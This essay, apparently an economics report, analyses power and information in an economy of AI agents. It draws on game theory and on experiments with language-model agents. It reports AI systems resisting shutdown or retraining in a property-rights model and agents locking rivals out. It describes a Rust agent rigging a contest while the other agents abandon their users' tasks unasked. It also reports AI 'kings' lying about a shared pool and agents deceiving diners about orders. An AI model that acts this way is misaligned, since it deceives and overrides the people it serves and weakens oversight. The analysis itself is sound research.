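This requires that anyone can make copies. If one company controls a model, it can limit the number of copies, charge $15 an hour and keep $13 after the $2 running cost. It also requires that chips don't become scarce. If they do, the copies bid up the price of running on them. The wage and the running cost might then both be $12 instead of $2, but the agents would be no richer, because the extra $10 would go to the chips' owners.

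An agent that earns $2 in this market is not exploited under the pay test, since one more copy adds only $2, or under Wertheimer's test, since $2 is the competitive price. It might be exploited under Roemer's test, because if the agents left with an equal share of the chips, they could keep the $10 that now goes to the owners. But applying Roemer's test requires counting the people who get shares, and an agent that copied itself a thousand times could claim a thousand shares, a problem nobody has had to settle for human workers.

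### What would be worth seizing

When labour costs little more than the computing power it runs on, there is little to gain from holding a worker captive, as Domar's landowner found when land filled up. Force might still be profitable against an agent that nobody can copy, perhaps because it alone has some valuable records. A law that limited copying would keep agents' wages up by making labour scarce again, but that scarcity would also restore the motive for holding workers captive.

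Companies may go on owning agents even when they have a weaker motive to bind them. A lord had to pay guards to stop peasants from leaving, but a company that owns a model has the law on its side and pays almost nothing to keep it, so it may have no reason to free its agents. The comparison with Domar's crowded estate is too optimistic here, since he expected owners to find slaves more troublesome than free workers.

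Computing power, and the energy that runs it, would take the place of land. If the owner of a data centre charges each of a million copies $10 an hour to run on its chips, the owner receives $10 million an hour from workers who are all free to leave. A rival that would spend nothing on capturing workers might therefore spend a great deal to take control of the data centre, through the courts or by force. The distribution of power determines how much the rival would spend, and whether a powerful party would rather tax the owner than replace him.

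### Who loses

An agent that bargains badly loses money for the person or company it represents, as the weaker model in Project Deal did for the seller of the broken bike. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, cite studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently beat a weaker consumer agent. They expect gaps between people with and without agents, between good agents and bad ones, and between those who can run one agent and those who can run thousands. Knowing things the other side doesn't is a separate advantage.

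This could be exploitation by Wertheimer's standard, which rules out taking unfair advantage of someone's limited ability to make decisions. A person who hands her decisions to a poor agent has limited that ability, even if she could decide well herself. But the gap may not last. Sharp and colleagues note that agents are getting cheaper, and that for many tasks the best agent may be only slightly better than one that is good enough. If everybody had a good enough agent to compare prices and spot tricks, companies might find it harder to exploit consumers than they do now.

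People who lose their work to AI could suffer more than a customer who overpays, yet nobody may be exploiting them. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an overview of research, cites work suggesting that if AI mainly replaces workers, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital might approach 100 per cent. It compares such a country to one where a small elite lives on revenue from natural resources. Workers have often been able to demand a say in politics because the economy needed them, but the elite in such a country would not need them.

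Displaced people would be better off if they could leave with an equal share of the machines. But if the owners no longer use their labour, the owners would lose nothing by leaving with what they already have, so Roemer's later condition for exploitation fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that the unemployed may be oppressed, but that nobody exploits them unless somebody gains from their lack of work. Displaced people would also lack a protection that serfs had, because a lord needed his serfs alive.

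Whether anyone can wrong the agent itself is unresolved. Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe the disagreement in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Some philosophers think that a being matters morally if it has conscious experiences. Others think that it must also be able to feel pleasure or pain, and still others that having goals that others can frustrate is enough. Scientists also have several competing theories of what produces consciousness. No test can yet determine whether an agent that spends its whole existence earning its own electricity is a victim.

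### Property and contract rights for AI systems

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, propose giving some AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. These systems would be roughly independent parties that can plan strategically and act in the world, and their goals would conflict with people's. The proposal aims to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the systems have feelings.

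In their model, an AI company has good reason to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system has good reason to resist. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Both sides therefore attack, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

People might try to prevent this by giving the AI system some protection, such as a ban on deleting it. Suppose that, with this protection, people get 3,500 and the system gets 1,500 when people exploit it and it doesn't fight back. The system now prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But this works only because a one-sided attack was worth as much as 5,000. If it were worth 3,999, any protection that gave the system more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000. The system may also doubt that people will keep a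 promise that costs them money.

Contracts are different because both sides gain. Without courts, a buyer and a seller face the same problem as the two programmers with disk space to share. Honest trade would give each 3, but cheating an honest partner gives the cheat 5, so they don't trade and get 1 each. If a court makes a cheat pay the victim 3, cheating leaves only 2, and honest trade becomes the better choice. Salib and Goldstein argue that many such trades would eventually be worth far more than anything either side could take by force. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. The AI system would need property rights to keep what it earned, but probably not a vote. It would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence.

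These rights would also improve an agent's outside option. An agent that can own computing power, or rent it from whoever it likes, is harder to coerce than one whose only provider can shut it down. But Hanson's argument would still apply to agents with the right to make contracts, and a free agent with ordinary skills would still earn about $2 an hour.

AI companies have an obvious reason to object to property rights for AI, since they now own these systems and everything the systems produce. Salib and Goldstein criticise welfare rights as a costly gift from people to AI, but property rights could also be a costly gift from the companies. Society as a whole might gain from the change while the companies that would have to accept it, like Domar's slave owner, would lose.

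A deeper problem is that people might have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems could be better than people at everything and still hire them, because an AI system's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. This argument, which economists call comparative advantage, is sound but doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI system does in one hour what takes a person four. If an hour of computing costs $2, nobody will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. If computing is so scarce that an hour costs $400, the person could earn up to $100 an hour. Human wages would therefore depend on computing power staying expensive, and if data centres and farms compete for the same land and energy, food might become expensive too.

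AI systems might also use their earnings to become strong enough to harm people. Salib and Goldstein think this unlikely, because a system that profits from trade has a reason to keep the peace. That reason weakens as the trade becomes less valuable. If human work is worth 50 cents an hour, an AI system would lose little by doing without it. People who own computing power would still have something to sell, but a strong enough system could seize the computing power instead of buying it.

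## How the distribution of power changes the outcome

Whether a party takes what it wants or trades for it depends on how much power each side has, and on what kind of power it is. Four kinds matter most:

- Force is the ability to take or destroy what others have, or to shut them out.
- Resources are what a party owns, such as money, chips and data.
- An essential position is control over something that others can't do without or get around.
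- Skill is the ability to get more out of the same resources, for example by bargaining well.

A party can have one kind of power without the others. In 1307 the Knights Templar were among the richest lenders in Europe, but King Philip IV of France, who owed them money, had more soldiers. He arrested the French Templars and never repaid them. An AI agent could similarly be the best negotiator in a market and still run on a machine that somebody else can switch off.

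### What superior force wins

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described conflict with a simple formula. If two sides put F₁ and F₂ into fighting over a prize, the first side's chance of winning it, or its share if they divide it, is

F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in force is. A side with twice the other's force wins 67 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 94 per cent if m is 4. Trench warfare had a low m, because even a much larger army gained little ground.

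One might expect the strong to keep getting stronger. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often catch up instead, because they have reason to fight harder. Suppose one side has resources of 90 and the other has 10. Each divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the fight determines how they split everything that both have produced. The poorer side could produce at most 10, so it does better to put all its resources into fighting over the richer side's output. The richer side loses more by neglecting production. If each makes the best choice it can, given the other's, the simplest version of the model gives:

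| | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer side's spending on fighting | 10 | 10 |
| Richer side's spending on fighting | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| Total production | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| Poorer side's income | 21.6 | 4.8 |
| Richer side's income | 46.8 | 66.0 |

The poorer side starts with 10 per cent of the resources. It ends with 32 per cent of the income if m, the decisiveness of conflict, is 1, but only 7 per cent if m is 4. In both cases, fighting uses up about 30 per cent of the original resources. Hirshleifer found that the richer side increases its lead only when conflict is decisive enough. He called the poorer side's gains in less decisive conflicts the paradox of power, and thought it helped explain why politics so often moves income from the rich to the poor.

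The poorer side can catch up only if nobody can stop it from fighting. An independent agent on rented chips may not have this freedom, because the chips' owner can switch it off before a fight begins. Conflicts between programs may also have a very high m. For example, when one agent changes the passwords on a shared machine, the others lose everything at once.

### Agents that can lock each other out

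Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks comes close to this case. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The copies had equal power, and any of them could end the contest by locking the others out. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and each run lasted up to four hours. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to a settlement. Some runs never ended in any of these ways.

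Equal power didn't determine the outcome, since copies of Mythos 5 nearly always made peace, while copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually did not. Skill at the task doesn't explain the difference either. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before they made peace. In some runs, the winner then restored the others' access. This was possible only because a lockout, unlike a killing, can be undone.

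In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent using Rust, a fast language, looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their users' tasks without anyone asking those users. The agents had replaced force with a rule, but the power to choose the rule still affected the outcome.

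All three agents in each run were copies of one model, and agents from rival companies might find a truce harder to reach.

### An economy ruled by strength

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, models an economy in which the strong can take anything from the weak. Suppose A is stronger than B, who is stronger than C, and they find three computers. A takes the fastest, B takes the faster of the other two, and C gets the last one. This arrangement is stable because the only computers that B and C would prefer belong to someone stronger.

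It is also efficient in the economist's sense, since no reshuffle could make one of them better off without making another worse off. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a general version of this result and compare it with the standard result for markets, where initial ownership has the role that strength has in the jungle. An outcome can therefore be efficient even if the weak do badly.

Nobody in the jungle wastes resources on fighting, because everyone knows who would win. The weak get something because the strong can use only so much. But an AI agent with more chips can run more copies of itself, so there is no obvious limit to how much it can use. If A could use all three computers, B and C would get none.

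The model also takes the supply of goods as given. If B and C had to build the computers, they would have little reason to build good ones for A to take. A strong party that wants others to keep producing has to leave them some of the output.

### A ruler who plans to stay

Mancur Olson based a theory of government on the difference between roving and stationary bandits in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds and moves on, so people stop producing things worth stealing. A stationary bandit stays, takes a regular share as tax and keeps other robbers out. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed people heavily but defeated the roving bandit White Wolf's army. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

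Suppose people would produce 100 without taxes, and that a tax rate of t reduces this to 100(1 − t). The tax then brings in 100t(1 − t), which is highest when t is 50 per cent. Now suppose the ruler also owns a share s of the economy that he taxes. His total income is the tax plus his share of what remains:

100(1 − t) × (t + s(1 − t)).

The tax rate he prefers falls quickly as his share rises:

| Ruler's stake in the economy | Tax he prefers | Output | Ruler's income | Everyone else's income |
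|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 per cent | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One-third | 25 per cent | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| One-half | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

With a half stake, he would lose money even from a 1 per cent tax. He would collect 0.99, but his half of the after-tax income would shrink by 0.995. Olson and Martin McGuire later used this reasoning to argue that a democratic majority taxes less than a dictator does, because the majority earns much of the income it taxes.

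A company that rents computing power to millions of agents is in a similar position to the ruler. If it also owned shares in the businesses those agents run, it would have a reason to charge them less. But a ruler who expects to lose power next year has little reason to care about next year's output, and an AI company that fears a rival will overtake it within months may not plan far ahead either.

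The theory also depends on output falling when the tax rises. People work less if they keep less. An independent agent might too, if it has other uses for its time, but if it works equally hard whatever it earns, the ruler has no reason to limit the tax. If output stayed at 100 at any tax rate, the ruler would take everything except the agents' running costs. Delegates are somewhat better protected, because their principals can stop using them when the tax gets too high.

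### Language models as bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested how language models use this kind of power. It adapted an experiment on people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money out, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. A dollar taken out earns the taker about 33 cents, while a dollar left in earns each of the four 25 cents.

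Borah ran four versions of the game. In the first, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the boss version, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the king version, the agent who chooses last can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie.

Borah ran each version five times per model. For six of the models, the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was:

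| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the rate among equals, the survival rate across all eleven models that Borah tested was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss, 72.7 per cent lower with a king, and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. In the six models above, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds.

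Even a greedy king would have kept the pool going if he had any foresight. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes it all earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes only $15 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, and he earns $5 from what he took plus $15 from what he left. He can do this for 11 rounds and then take everything in the last, for a total of $245. The kings who emptied the pool in the first round or two acted like roving bandits, when they could have earned almost ten times as much by acting like stationary ones.

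The models seem to have been able to recognise the better strategy. When Borah asked six of them to choose between taking the most at once and a sustainable strategy, they chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. In the king games that GPT-4o and o3 sustained to the end, the king took little until the final round and then a large share, much as Olson would expect of a ruler who knows when his reign will end.

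The models may have been imitating kings in stories. Borah checked this by calling the king "Agent D" and the others "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool and GPT-4o still preserved it in every run, so the names probably didn't cause the behavior.

The comparison with people is less reliable. Human kings took $18.16 on average, and GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round. But the people played only one round, in which taking everything would have paid best, so their restraint can't be interpreted the same way as GPT-4o's. The human figures may also be on a different scale, since Borah reports that the human peasants left the king $13.41, although the rules guaranteed him at least $30.

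Many of the models are old, and newer ones might plan better. Gemini-3.1-Flash, like GPT-4o, sustained the pool in every run with a king. The subordinate agents also had very little power. They couldn't talk to one another, punish the king or leave.

### Concessions and the threat of revolt

Real subjects can sometimes revolt. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites gave ordinary people the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolt.

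Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, all of which goes to a small elite. About once a decade, a war or a bad harvest gives everyone else a chance to revolt. A revolt would do lasting damage but would leave them with 20 a year. The elite can offer to share its income, but the others have no reason to believe it will keep sharing once the danger has passed. Even if the elite handed over the whole 100 this year, the others would get only 100 over the decade, compared with 200 from a revolt.

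The right to vote is a more believable offer, because it lets people set taxes in quiet years too. If they vote themselves 25 a year, they get 250 over the decade and have no reason to revolt. The elite keeps 75 a year instead of losing everything. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who extended the vote in 1832, said he wanted to prevent a revolution.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico gave a different explanation in 2004. They argued that much of the British elite wanted politicians to spend money on things like sewers and clean water instead of favours for small groups, and that a larger electorate gave politicians a reason to do so. If they are right, people without power can gain a say when this benefits enough of the people who have power.

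### When nobody needs human labour

Workers can also put pressure on an elite by refusing to work. If they produce 60% of the economy's output, a general strike threatens that 60%. If machines do nearly everything and people produce only 2%, the elite has little reason to concede more than that 2% to end a strike.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Each company may have good reason to replace its workers, because a competitor that did so first could drive it out of business.

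Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison with resource-rich countries in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people than one funded by taxes on their work. Drago and Laine recommend spreading control of AI widely and building systems that make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that oil did not generally make countries more authoritarian. But most adults in Norway still do work the country needs, so Norway is only a partial guide to a country where almost nobody does.

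Pensioners are perhaps a better example. Most of them no longer work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the vote is meant to preserve a concession after the threat that produced it has gone. People in many countries already have the vote, which helps because it would be much harder to win after their labour had lost its value. But workers also side with pensioners, because they expect to grow old themselves.

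Elections also depend on people who would refuse to help a leader ignore the result. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and officials have refused to falsify counts. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI could therefore matter more than replacing other workers.

If the AI agents that replaced people were independent parties, they might gain the leverage that workers had lost. An owner could restart one striking agent from an earlier copy, but that wouldn't help if every copy of the model had the same objection. The agents' leverage would be greatest if one model did most of the work and no other developer could offer a substitute.

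### Controlling what others need

An owner of something essential can take a large share of other people's income without force, as the agent with the only computer did when it took the whole 100. Sharp and colleagues expect cloud providers, banks and large software platforms to have this power in an economy of AI agents. Even a very capable agent can do little without access to other systems, so a platform can make it useless by refusing access. Sharp and colleagues suggest that open technical standards could weaken these gatekeepers by making it easier for agents to work elsewhere.

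AI agents could also create new gatekeepers. *Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025) points out that an agent that shops for many people pools their bargaining power. If it represents a quarter of the customers of a retailer like Target, it can threaten to take them elsewhere. It can also combine customers from different markets, such as 20 per cent of torch buyers and 15 per cent of tomato buyers. Better terms would attract more users, and more users would bring still better terms, until a few agents had most of the market. Agranat and Gal think this could happen even if the winning agents were no better than their rivals in any other way.

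Size alone doesn't guarantee a better price, though. Suppose a shop makes $4 on each customer. If 1,000 customers leave together, it loses $4,000, which is still $4 per customer. An even split of the surplus would therefore save each of them $2, whether they bargained together or separately. Pooling helps if losing many customers at once costs the shop more per customer than losing one. When one customer leaves, the shop can sell the tomatoes she would have bought to someone else, but when a quarter leave, many of the tomatoes will rot. Pooling also helps if the shop wouldn't bother to negotiate with a single customer, though AI agents may make small negotiations easy enough to be worthwhile.

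The customers may not keep everything their agent saves them. If the largest agent saves each user $2 and the best alternative saves only 50 cents, the largest can charge up to $1.50 before anyone has a reason to leave. Agranat and Gal warn that a dominant agent could keep much of the benefit. Users could prevent this if several agents were about equally large, or if a new one could quickly gather enough users to bargain well.

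Competition law may not stop such an agent from growing. Its share of any one market could stay well below the level at which authorities usually act, and its users have not conspired, since each merely chose the agent with the best terms. Agranat and Gal suggest limiting how much buying or selling power one agent can pool.

A shared agent could help the customers of a town's only broadband company keep to a pact, because it negotiates for all of them. Limiting every agent's size would remove that protection against the company, so it may be better to limit agents where sellers already compete and let them grow where one seller dominates.

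### Unequal skill

Even parties with equal resources can do very differently if one has a better agent. Several experiments have measured how much this matters.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronics, cars and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Weaker models bargaining against DeepSeek-R1 paid about 2 per cent more as buyers, and received 9.5 per cent less as sellers, than DeepSeek-R1 did against a copy of itself.

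When the price falls by 9.5 per cent, the seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. If a shop pays $80 for something that would have sold for $100, a price 9.5 per cent lower reduces its profit from $20 to $10.50.

The seller's model also affected the discount more than the buyer's did. The best and worst buyers got discounts that differed by only 2.6 percentage points when the seller was weak, while the gap between sellers was 14.9 points when the buyer was weak. This might favour large shops, which can afford strong models, over customers who rely on a small model on their phones. A small shop could also have more to lose from using a weak model than its customers do.

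Some agents failed in more basic ways, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which exceeded its principal's budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases. A larger budget also tended to make the agents worse at bargaining, because they often accepted the first price they could afford. The average discount was almost 9 points smaller at the budgets where agents bargained least than at those where they bargained most. Greater resources can therefore weaken a party if its agent spends them simply because they are available.

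Anthropic found a similar gap between strong and weak models in Project Deal, where the items and their owners were real. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the differences were 12 or 13 per cent. Unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer's model mattered almost as much as the seller's, perhaps because second-hand goods have no official price to start from.

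People with weaker agents hardly noticed the disadvantage, and rated their deals just as fair as people with stronger agents did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version of the market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

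These gaps may shrink as good models become cheaper, but Sharp and colleagues note that advantages can compound. A company whose agents are both good and numerous gains more than it would from the two advantages separately. Some people also get more out of the same agent than others do, so results could still differ if everyone had equal access.

Weaknesses shared by all agents can also shift power. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. With every model they tested, customers' agents strongly favoured whichever business made an offer first. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage over later ones at 10 to 30 times, although in the mildest case it was about 4.5. A business might therefore gain more from answering quickly than from improving what it sells.

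Choosing the first offer did the customer no harm if the competing offers were equally good. But the agents also made worse choices when they had more options. When GPT-5, with little time to reason, received 100 search results instead of three, its customers' total benefit fell by 44 per cent. It fell by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4 per cent with GPT-4o. These results suggest that whoever controls the search results has power over the customer even when the agent is free to choose. Because each market ran on a single model, they don't show how a strong agent would do against a weak one.

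### Distributions of power and their likely outcomes

Most real parties have several kinds of power at once. A cloud provider, for example, may have great resources and an essential position but no legal right to use force. The table describes simpler cases:

| Distribution of power | Likely outcome | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| One side is richer, but superior force is not very decisive | The poorer side fights harder and narrows the gap, at a cost to both | The richer side can switch the other off before it fights |
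| Force is equal, and one move can settle the conflict | Some agents lock the others out, and others agree to a truce | The agents' training, or a way to undo a lockout |
| Everyone knows who is strongest, and taking costs nothing | The weak keep only what the strong don't want | Strong agents that can use unlimited computing power leave nothing |
| One secure ruler owns part of the economy it taxes | Taxes are moderate and output stays high | A short time horizon, or agents that work equally hard whatever they earn |
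| An elite needs human workers and soldiers | The elite makes concessions to avoid strikes and revolts | AI replaces both groups |
| An elite needs neither | People keep what their votes and property can still protect | Officials or AI systems that help the elite ignore the law |
| One party controls something essential | It takes most of the gain without using force | A rival supplier or an open standard |
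| One agent bargains for many buyers | Sellers lower their prices, but the agent's provider may keep the savings | Users can easily move to an agent of similar size |
| Resources are equal, but one side has a better agent | The other side gets a somewhat worse price and may not notice | Good agents become cheap enough for everyone |

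## How the distribution of information changes the outcome

The owner of the only computer in town can charge a customer as much as using it is worth to her, but only if he knows how much that is. If he guesses too high, she refuses and both get nothing. A powerful party's gains therefore depend on what it knows about the other side, and a weak party can protect itself by keeping that information secret.

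A party to a deal can be in the dark about several things:

- A hidden fact is already true before the deal, such as a fault in a used car or the most a buyer would pay.
- A hidden action is something one side does afterwards without the other noticing, as when a supplier gives an agent less computing power than the customer paid for.
- A hidden intention is a plan or loyalty that one side conceals, as when a shopping agent recommends a hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer.

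A mechanic can inspect a car for faults, but the inspection won't show what the seller plans to do next week.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how hidden facts can destroy a market. Suppose a car is worth between $0 and $10,000 to its owner, with every amount equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows how good the car is.

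At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 to their owners on average, and therefore $4,500 to a buyer, so a buyer would lose $1,500 on average. A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then won't sell. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer. So nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

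Real used car markets survive because mechanics inspect cars, sellers offer warranties and dealers have reputations to lose. A market for AI agents has a further advantage. All copies of a model have the same skills, so one customer's thorough test of an accounting agent is useful to every other customer, whereas a mechanic has to inspect each car separately. But customers also need to know that they are getting the agent that was tested. If a supplier can quietly substitute a cheaper model, customers again can't judge the quality of what they are buying.

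### A bargain with two secrets

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied bargaining between a seller who privately knows its cost and a buyer who privately knows how much it values the item. They proved that when the possible costs and values overlap, no way of bargaining can make every worthwhile trade happen unless it forces someone to trade at a loss or an outsider subsidises it.

A buyer who admits to wanting something badly will pay more for it, so buyers understate their values and sellers overstate their costs. To completely remove the buyer's incentive to understate its value, the rules would have to give it the whole surplus from the trade, and they would have to do the same for the seller. The two would then receive twice what the trade produces, and an outsider would have to pay the difference.

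Suppose an AI agent is selling a small data file. The seller's cost, *c*, and the buyer's value, *v*, are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6 of a dollar, or about 17 cents. (The average includes the half of all cases in which the cost is higher than the value and there should be no trade.)

When both amounts are secret, the best method makes the trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A simple way to achieve this is for both sides to write down a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium of this game, the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the file is worth 60 cents to the buyer and costs the seller 45, the buyer offers about 48 cents and the seller asks for 55, so they miss a gain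 of 15 cents.

This method misses 44 per cent of worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones. The difference *d* between value and cost has density 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from *d* = 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

That is 84 per cent of the possible 1/6.

The outcome changes if the seller can name a price that the buyer must accept or refuse. A seller who can't see the buyer's value does best to ask for (1 + *c*)/2, which is halfway between its cost and the highest possible value. A seller who can see the value asks for just under that value whenever it exceeds the cost. As percentages of the possible gain, the results are:

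| What the parties know, and how they set the price | Total | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both amounts are secret, and they use the best method | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Both amounts are secret, and the seller names the price | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| The seller sees the buyer's value and names the price | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both see everything and split the gain equally | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When a seller who sets the price learns how much the buyer values the good, the total gain from trade rises by a third and the buyer's share falls to zero. Giving one side more information can therefore make an economy more productive while leaving the other side with nothing.

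The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure, so it still applies to AI agents that can haggle for hours at almost no cost. Competition helps more, because the loss from secrecy shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join a market and each trader becomes less able to move the price by exaggerating. The problem is therefore most serious when two parties depend on each other, like the coal mine and the power plant.

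### A supplier who learns about its customer

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how negotiations between AI agents change when the supplier learns more. The supplier knew its own cost, and the purchaser knew the most it could pay. They negotiated for up to ten rounds, with the supplier speaking first, and made a deal if they both named the same price. The supplier's cost and the purchaser's limit were $40 and $120 in one set of negotiations and $70 and $150 in the other, so the surplus was $80 in both.

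The researchers gave the supplier four levels of knowledge. At the first it knew only its cost. At the second it also had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. At the third it knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and at the fourth it also knew the purchaser's exact limit. They then measured the supplier's share of the surplus:

(price − cost) / (limit − cost).

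The supplier got its largest share when it knew the purchaser's limit. It got 56 per cent in the first set (a price of about $85) and 68 per cent in the second (about $124). But when the supplier in the second set knew that the purchaser was desperate and didn't know its limit, the two almost never made a deal. Huang and colleagues call this a complete market failure and report no such failure in the first set.

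These results roughly match the theory. A supplier with a desperate customer has reason to hold out for a high price, but if it doesn't know the customer's limit, it may hold out for too much. Even the best-informed suppliers got much less than the 100 per cent in the table above, perhaps because they couldn't name a price and end the discussion.

The evidence is thin, though, with only three negotiations in each condition. The researchers couldn't match their published records of agreements to the conditions, so readers can't use those records to check the market failure. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second. The purchaser's situation also seems to have got worse between levels. It was in a hurry at the second level and had no alternative at the third, so the results may reflect a weaker purchaser as well as a better-informed supplier.

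### Promises at a shared table

Agents also have to judge one another's intentions. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several games, including one in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives the diner $10 worth of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5 worth. Ordering the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, a fifth of the $6 price difference, so it is the better choice for each diner whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each gains $2, compared with $3 if all five order the cheap dish.

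In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would order and then ordered. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta. Each group played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this twenty times. When the odd one out announced first, the average gains per round were:

| Group | The lone agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | $0.82 | $2.37 |
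| One Llama, four Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| One GPT, four Claude | $2.00 | $2.00 |

If the other four always order the expensive dish, Llama loses $3.80 each time it orders the cheap one, and each of the others gains $1.20. The averages fit this pattern closely if Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude.

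Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk, meaning costless, non-binding statements. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, gaining $0.23 with GPT and losing $0.10 with Claude.

This explanation fits GPT better than Claude. The GPT agents misled the others about 79 per cent of the time when Llama announced first, compared with about 14 per cent for the Claude agents, yet Llama lost more to Claude. Llama may just tend to order the cheap dish. In all-Llama groups, the agents nearly always ordered it, although they usually announced the expensive one. If so, teaching Llama to distrust announcements wouldn't help it much. Llama also wasn't always the victim. Two Llamas at a table with three GPT agents gained $4.38 each, $2.85 more than the GPT agents did.

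In the first round, about nine in ten of the Claude and GPT agents deceived the others by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all honestly announced the expensive dish, and their ratings of one another's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They still gained only $2 each, because knowing that the others would order the expensive dish gave them no reason to order the cheap one. Honesty only protected each side from being the only one to order the cheap dish. To get the $3, they would have needed a way to commit to ordering it, such as programs that can read each other.

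The researchers tested only three models in six games, with five agents and ten rounds. They warn that a model's written plan may not reflect what causes its choice, and they caution against using their figures to estimate how often deployed systems deceive. The gaps were smaller in most of the other games, where one agent's restraint doesn't directly benefit the others.

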